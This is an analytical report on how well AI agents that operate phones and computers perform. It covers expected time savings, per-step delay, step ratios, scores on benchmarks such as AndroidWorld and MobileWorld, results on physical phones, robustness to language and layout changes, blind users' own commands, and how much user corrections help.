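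| Success rate | Expected time with the agent | Compared with 60 seconds by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 seconds | 33% less |
| 90% | 49 seconds | 18% less |
| 80% | 58 seconds | 3% less |
| 60% | 76 seconds | 27% more |

An agent that is a third faster than a person when it works saves little time if it fails one time in five. Some mistakes take far more than 30 seconds to fix. For example, if the agent orders the wrong pizza, the user may have to phone the restaurant.

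Timing only successful attempts leaves out the time lost to failed ones. It can also make a weak agent look fast, because the tasks it completes tend to be short and easy. A fair comparison either includes the failures, as in the formula, or covers only the tasks that both agents completed.

### Delay per step

Agents spend much of their time waiting for the language model. *ElderBench* measures the average delay per step, which covers the model's thinking time and the time needed to turn its answer into an action. It doesn't include the time spent speaking the request, performing the tap or waiting for the next page to load.

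| Model | Delay per step | Ten steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 6.7 seconds | 67 seconds | 47.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.4 seconds | 74 seconds | 29.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.0 seconds | 80 seconds | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 13.1 seconds | 131 seconds | 23.3% |

A ten-step pizza order with Gemini-3-Flash takes 80 seconds, or 100 if each page takes another two seconds to load. The fastest model in the comparison completed the fewest tasks, so low delay alone is a poor guide to how much time a user would save. The slowest completed almost as few, so extra thinking time doesn't guarantee better results.

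### Step ratio

An agent's total time also depends on how many steps it takes. The step ratio compares this with the number a person needs:

step ratio = agent's steps / person's steps

A ratio of 1 means the agent used as many steps as the person. If the agent takes 14 steps to place an order that takes the person ten, the ratio is 1.4, and at 8 seconds a step the agent takes 112 seconds instead of the 80 it would take with ten steps.

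*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) worked out the steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld and compared them with the records of 16 agents that operate desktop computers. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

Some of that range comes from the researchers counting the steps in each human route in two ways. In one, every click and keystroke command is a step. In the other, actions that a person could do without looking at the screen again, such as clicking on a text box, typing and pressing Enter, count as one step. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.6 steps by the first count and 5.9 by the second, so an agent that took 20 steps on an average spreadsheet task would have a step ratio of 1.5 or 3.4.

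Abhyankar and colleagues also timed Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, on 37 of the tasks. One task, creating a user account with limited access, took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took 12 minutes, though they estimate a typical user could do it in under 30 seconds. The agent spent 75% to 94% of the time planning the next step and reflecting on the last one, both of which require calls to a large model. Taking screenshots and performing the actions took only a few per cent.

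The delay also grew during a task, because the agent sent the model a record of all its earlier steps each time. Later steps could take three times as long as the first ones. Multiplying an average delay by the number of steps may therefore underestimate the time for a long task. An agent that goes off course takes more steps, and the later ones are slower.

Abhyankar and colleagues propose a score that combines success with directness. A completed task scores the number of steps a person took divided by the number the agent took, and a failed task scores zero. An agent that takes 20 steps to complete a task that a person completes in ten therefore scores 0.5. A separate penalty for failures depends on how much of the step limit the agent used, so an agent that gives up early is penalized less than one that runs out of steps.

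| Agent | Tasks completed | Score, every action a step | Score, actions grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |

UI-TARS-1.5 completed slightly more tasks, but Agent S2 completed them more directly. The paper's introduction lists 42.5% success and 17.4% on the strictest score as the best agent's results, but the two figures come from different agents.

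These agents date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. By 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 70% of OSWorld tasks in tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, and newer models probably also take fewer unnecessary steps. The 12-minute line-spacing change is therefore a poor guide to current speeds, though it shows how much an agent's success rate and its usefulness can differ.

### Time the user can spend on something else

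Users sometimes care more about how much of their attention a task takes than how long it takes to finish. Suppose an order takes 50 seconds by hand. With an agent, the user speaks for 10 seconds, the agent works for 80, and the user checks the result for 10. The order takes twice as long but needs only 20 seconds of the user's attention, 60% less. That may suit someone who is cooking, but it doesn't suit someone standing at a counter waiting to show a ticket.

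Users benefit from this trade only if they can look away while the agent works. In Vu and colleagues' study, participants mostly couldn't, because they gave most of the steps aloud and had to watch for each result. Two participants asked for a loading indicator so they could tell when the program was still working. VASTA needed only one command for a whole task, so its users could have done something else during the replay, but its study timed only the replay.

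None of the three studies of voice-operated phones measured how much attention users had to give. That would require recording the time people spend speaking, watching, answering the agent's questions and correcting mistakes, and reporting it separately from the total. The times in these studies include all the time the tool was working, even when the user had nothing to do.

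## How results change on real phones with real users

Participants in these user studies tried agents built between 2019 and 2025. Agents have since improved a great deal, at least on the live tests AndroidWorld and MobileWorld.

### Scores in late 2026

AndroidWorld is now too easy for the best agents, five of which have perfect scores on its public leaderboard. Models that operate the phone without much extra software score in the mid-80s. In September 2026, vivo AI Lab listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 85.3% and its own BlueLM-GUI, a much smaller model, at 84.9%.

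The same product can score very differently when someone else runs the test. Midscene.js's developers report a 93.1% success rate from a single try. *Coati* (2026), which presents an agent that installs like an ordinary app, tested what appears to be the same product under the same conditions as its own agent and measured 59.1%. The Coati agent averaged 86.5% over three runs, which ranged from 82.8% to 89.7%. Midscene's higher figure may come from a stronger language model, and researchers usually know their own agent's settings better than a rival's.

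When Kong and colleagues published the MobileWorld test in 2025, the best score on tasks that need only the phone's screen was 55.6%. These tasks exclude those in which the agent has to ask the user a question or use an outside tool. By July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent-27B had reached 82.1% on the same tasks, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Raising the limit from 50 steps to 100 increased its score to 85.5%, or about four more tasks, so few of its failures came from running out of steps.

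### One agent on five tests

UI-Venus-2-9B, a small open model from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, has scores on both tests and on three others. vivo AI Lab measured the score on physical phones, and *Trace2World* (2026), a paper on rebuilding real apps as simulations, lists the others.

| Test | Where the agent works | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Simulated phone, open-source and built-in apps | 80.2% |
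| MobileWorld, screen-only tasks | Simulated phone, substitutes for commercial apps | 65.8% |
| Trace2World-Bench | Simulated copies of real apps | 56.8% |
| MobileGym | Simulated copies of real apps | 52.7% |
| vivo's test | Physical phones, mostly third-party apps | 49.6% |

Task length could explain the whole 14-point gap between the top two rows. GPT-5 needed about 1.94 times as many steps on MobileWorld tasks as on AndroidWorld tasks. If every step carried the same risk of failure, an agent that completes 80.2% of the shorter tasks would complete 0.802^1.94, or 65%, of the longer ones. The close match with the reported 65.8% may be partly luck, because the step counts come from a different agent and errors tend to cluster in the same hard tasks.

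The same calculation fails for MAI-UI-8B, another small open model. Its 70.7% on AndroidWorld would predict 51% on MobileWorld, but it scored 27.5%. Most MobileWorld tasks involve several apps, so an agent has to remember what it read in one app while working in another, and MAI-UI-8B may be worse at this. Other models also lost more than task length would predict. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* compared leaderboard scores in May 2026 and found that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B fell from 69.8% to 43.9% and Qwen3-VL-235B from 63.7% to 12.8%.

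UI-Venus-2 came out in September 2026, nine months after MobileWorld, so its developers had time to train it for similar tasks. Whatever the reason, one agent lost 14 points between the two tests and another lost 51, so an AndroidWorld score alone isn't enough to predict how large the drop will be.

### Simulated and physical phones

Success rates fall less than these gaps suggest when an agent moves from a simulated phone to a physical one, provided the tasks stay the same. *Trace2World* ran 100 tasks both in its simulated apps and on physical phones, and the outcomes agreed in 85.0% of cases. The agent succeeded only in the simulation in 10.7% of cases and only on the phone in about 4.3%, so the simulation overstated success by roughly six percentage points.

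The quality of the simulation affects how well the gains carry over to real phones, though. The researchers normally checked their simulated apps against recordings of the real ones. When they skipped this and let the software check its own work, an agent trained in the simulated apps gained 17.7 points there but only 9.7 on physical phones.

Companies that publish results from physical phones generally use their own tasks, and their scores vary much more. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes an agent that completed 82.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 42.0% of those in HyMobileWorld, the developers' own test on physical phones with Chinese apps. BlueLM-GUI scored slightly higher on vivo's phones (87.4%) than on AndroidWorld. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 92.2% on its developers' phone test, ten points above its score on the simulated MobileWorld.

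| Model | AndroidWorld | HyMobileWorld (phones) | vivo's test (phones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueLM-GUI | 84.9% | not tested | 87.4% |
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | 42.0% | not tested |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 77.6% | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5% | 44.7% | 80.8% |

ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro completed 44.7% of tasks on one company's phones and 80.8% on another's, so readers can tell little about how hard a test was just from knowing it used real phones.

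vivo AI Lab's results also show how little AndroidWorld reveals about performance on its own test. Apart from BlueLM-GUI, 19 models have scores on both, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.09, which is effectively zero. The main reason is probably the large share of vivo's requests that require the agent to consult the user. An agent that passes a payment page without handing over control fails even if it completes the order. AndroidWorld has nothing similar.

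The 87.4% success rate excludes some failures that a user would notice. If an expired login, a redesigned app or a network error ruins a run, vivo's engineers reset the phone and run the request again. That is reasonable when comparing models, but for a user the request would still have failed. If such problems affected one attempt in ten, a user would see a success rate of about 79%.

vivo AI Lab also measured what practice on physical phones is worth, using an easier set of requests. Before the last stage of training, its model completed 74.9% of them. Further training on stored recordings left it at 73.9%, while training on live phones raised it to 82.0%.

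### The same task in another app

Phones with the same software can still have different apps for the same job. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) reports that agents' average success rate on AndroidWorld's contacts tasks was 84.6% in Google Contacts and 62.8%, 50.0%, 33.3% and 9.0% in four alternatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every attempt in four of the five apps but only half in the hardest one. Each model made six attempts per app at these tasks, so the results for single models are rough. Success rates varied less across clock apps, with averages between 47.0% and 74.4%.

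### Other people's content

Two people using the same app see different songs, chats and orders. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) measured how this affects agents by filling simulated versions of ten apps, including Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content for ten invented users. Each user had 120 matching tasks. In half, the agent had to find an item that every user had, and in the other half, an item from that user's own content.

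Six agents completed an average of 50.0% of the tasks. Averages for individual users ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, a gap of 9.3 points. With 720 attempts per user, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 6 points between the best and worst of ten identical users, so each user's content probably explains only part of the difference. The wording of the request mattered more, with agents completing 59.3% of tasks that named the item and 40.7% of tasks that only described it.

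MAI-UI-8B completed 53.4% of all tasks, but only 25.8% of tasks succeeded for all ten users. Some of that gap is ordinary variation between runs.

Park and colleagues also scored the intermediate goals within each task. Agents scored 12.1 points lower on these goals when screens showed personal content than when screens looked the same for everyone. They often opened a similar item instead of the right one, such as a post with nearly the same title higher up the page. However, screens with personal content tend to be long lists of similar items, which might be harder for agents even if the content weren't personal.

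The difference was smaller in recordings of 83 people using their own phones. Agents did 4.9 points worse on parts of a session where the screen showed text that only one user had, though those parts also involved different tasks and apps. The problem seems at least partly fixable, since training one agent to do equally well for eight other invented users raised its success rate on the original ten from 55.1% to 64.5%.

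### Language, theme and layout

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 149 tasks designed around what users want instead of what each app can do. The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro with a second model to find the buttons, completed 36.9% of them. A separate experiment used 20 tasks in five versions: the original, one with the instruction in Chinese, one with it reworded, one in the phone's dark theme, and one on a tablet held sideways.

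Gong and colleagues scored each agent on the share of the 20 tasks it completed in all five versions. Six of the nine agents scored zero and the best scored 15%. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that small changes are enough to break current agents. But the agents completed only 10% to 40% of the tasks in their original versions, so none could have scored highly.

| Version | Successes in 180 attempts |
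|---|---|
| Original | 35 |
| Instruction in Chinese | 34 |
| Instruction reworded | 36 |
| Dark theme | 35 |
| Tablet held sideways | 20 |

Only the tablet layout reduced the number of tasks completed, by more than 40%. The other changes affected which tasks an agent completed but not how many. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, completed seven tasks in the original version and seven in the dark theme, but there were only three tasks it completed in every version. Rerunning the original version five times would also have produced some inconsistency, so it isn't clear how much of this the changes caused.

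Agents did worse on requests that don't match the state of the phone. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete all three notes in a folder that contains four, and the agent should point out the mismatch before deleting anything. No agent passed more than 13.6% of such tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 4.6%.

### Apps that agents can't read

DailyDroid, a set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, covered 25 apps, including Instagram, Spotify and Reddit, which simulated tests usually leave out. Of the 300 runs, 209 failed. The totals below combine the causes of failure for both models, with and without screenshots.

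| Cause | Failed runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't get the app's interface | 104 | 50% |
| The model chose the wrong action | 27 | 13% |
| The agent missed a particular button or field | 26 | 12% |
| The agent couldn't carry out the right action | 20 | 10% |
| The run reached the limit of 10 steps | 11 | 5% |
| The app's design was confusing | 10 | 5% |
| The model misjudged its progress | 7 | 3% |
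| The task was impossible or unclear | 4 | 2% |

Half of the failures came from apps that didn't give the agent a usable list of on-screen elements. A better language model could not have prevented these, and screenshots didn't help because the agent could only tap elements on the list. An agent that taps positions on a screenshot might avoid many of these failures. Confusing designs also caused failures, including a timer on which the agent typed the 5 of "25 minutes" before the 2.

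The models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, are old, and the phone was simulated, so the shares are better evidence of what goes wrong in popular apps than of how often current agents fail.

### Blind users' own commands

In all these tests, researchers chose the tasks. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead let eight blind people use an agent for whatever they wanted over three weeks. The study covered desktop software on Windows computers, not phones, so its percentages can't be applied to phone agents. It is still a useful record of what people request when they choose the tasks themselves.

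The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 programs, mostly Microsoft Office. Many were versions of the same request, such as inserting tables of different sizes, so the researchers grouped them into 304 intents. Four people did each task themselves to find out which steps it needed, then judged the agent's attempts.

The agent ran on GPT-5 and completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34.3%, getting through an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before it went wrong, and made no useful progress on the remaining 13.2%. The researchers later reran every command with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. Newer models are now available and would probably complete more of the same commands.

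The published confidence interval for GPT-5, 49.8% to 55.3%, is calculated as if the 1,258 commands were independent. But they came from eight people who often repeated a request, so results from another eight people could easily fall outside that range.

Many failures happened near the end of a task. When asked to save a file as a PDF, the agent opened the export menu and chose PDF but never pressed Save. When asked to insert a table of 15 by 15 cells, it stopped at the largest size on the visible grid and didn't open the dialog for bigger tables. Someone who can see the screen would notice this at once, but a blind user may have to search the document to find what is missing.

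Some participants also kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped requesting a type of task after it had failed a few times. The 52.5% covers only the commands they were still willing to give.

### Assistants on sale

Most of these scores are for research models, but some phones already come with assistants that operate apps. Google's Gemini does this on the Pixel 11 and, since a November 2026 update, on the Pixel 10 in the US, India, Japan and the UK. It works only in supported apps and needs permission for each one. It stops at the checkout page, where the user reviews the order and pays.

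In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, a review for Android Authority, Singh (2026) describes using Gemini to check Uber prices for a trip to the airport, fill a grocery basket and repeat an old coffee order. All three worked, although the shopping took "a bit of back-and-forth". Singh also reports practical details that a benchmark would miss. Google's instructions mention a setting that turns the feature on, but Singh's phone didn't have one, and the only way to find out whether the feature was available was to try it.

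These trials show that the feature can do such errands, but not how often it succeeds. Three successes in three tries would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and an agent that fails half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. Singh also chose the errands and decided what counted as success. A tester would need about 200 requests per agent to tell one that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80%.

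It is unclear whether Google has published a success rate for the feature. Other companies have tested Gemini models on physical phones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.2% on the Qwen team's tasks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 78.3% on vivo's. The models ran inside other companies' software, so the scores don't apply directly to the assistant on a Pixel.

vivo AI Lab does publish a figure for BlueLM-GUI. Its 87.4% is a share of whole requests, with no credit for partial completion, and several model judges must all agree that an attempt succeeded. When they disagree, a person decides. But vivo wrote the requests, trained the agent and ran the test.

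OpenAI may be working on something similar. In *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) found text in the ChatGPT app's code for features that would place calls, send messages, control music and read the screen. OpenAI hasn't released these features, there are no performance figures, and the code doesn't show that ChatGPT would operate other apps by tapping on the screen.

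An assistant can also stop working because app companies object to it. Zhang and colleagues mention ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which had special access to the screen on a prototype Nubia phone made by ZTE. Popular apps soon restricted it over security and privacy concerns, and ByteDance had to reduce what the assistant could do. Tests with simulated or open-source apps can't show this risk.

### When users can step in

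Tests may also understate how well agents work, because in most of them nobody is there to help. In real use, people can rephrase a request, answer a question or stop the agent before it makes things worse. The large gains from rewriting the ElderBench requests suggest that a clearer second attempt could help a lot. Singh's shopping needed some conversation, so it would probably have counted as two failures in a test that allowed none.

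Repeating the same command is less useful, because agents tend to fail the same tasks again. Corrections can help more, depending on when they come. Lim and colleagues took 312 failed attempts at AndroidWorld tasks, located the first mistake in each, and had a range of agents continue from around that point. Starting just before the mistake, much as if a user had said "go back", gave a higher success rate than starting just after it. The gain was 8.8 points for mistakes made after three steps or fewer and 3.4 points for those made after seven or more.

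The researchers also left the mistake in place and supplied the next action, as a user might by saying "tap Save". After late mistakes, the success rate was 5.9 points higher with a correct action than with a wrong one, but after early mistakes the correct action made no useful difference. These are modest gains from a single correction, and a user could give several.

An agent also has to handle corrections. VenusBench-Mobile includes tasks in which the user changes the request afterwards or interrupts with a new one, such as asking the agent to delete a note it is still creating. Gemini 3 Pro completed 20% of these tasks, and the other eight agents completed none.

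Asking users to confirm an action makes mistakes less harmful, but not less frequent. If Gemini puts the wrong pizza in the basket, the user can see it on the checkout page and loses a minute instead of the price of a pizza. A success rate counts either outcome as a failure. Partly completed commands can also be useful. If participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study could have finished all of theirs with a little extra effort, the agent would have been of some use for 87% of commands, although checking and finishing the work takes time. One participant wanted the agent "to ask me before clicking something important."

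Users also learn what not to request. If an agent completes 52.5% of someone's requests, and a fifth of the requests are of a kind that always fails, its success rate rises to 66% once the person stops making those requests. The agent hasn't improved, and the person is doing more by hand.
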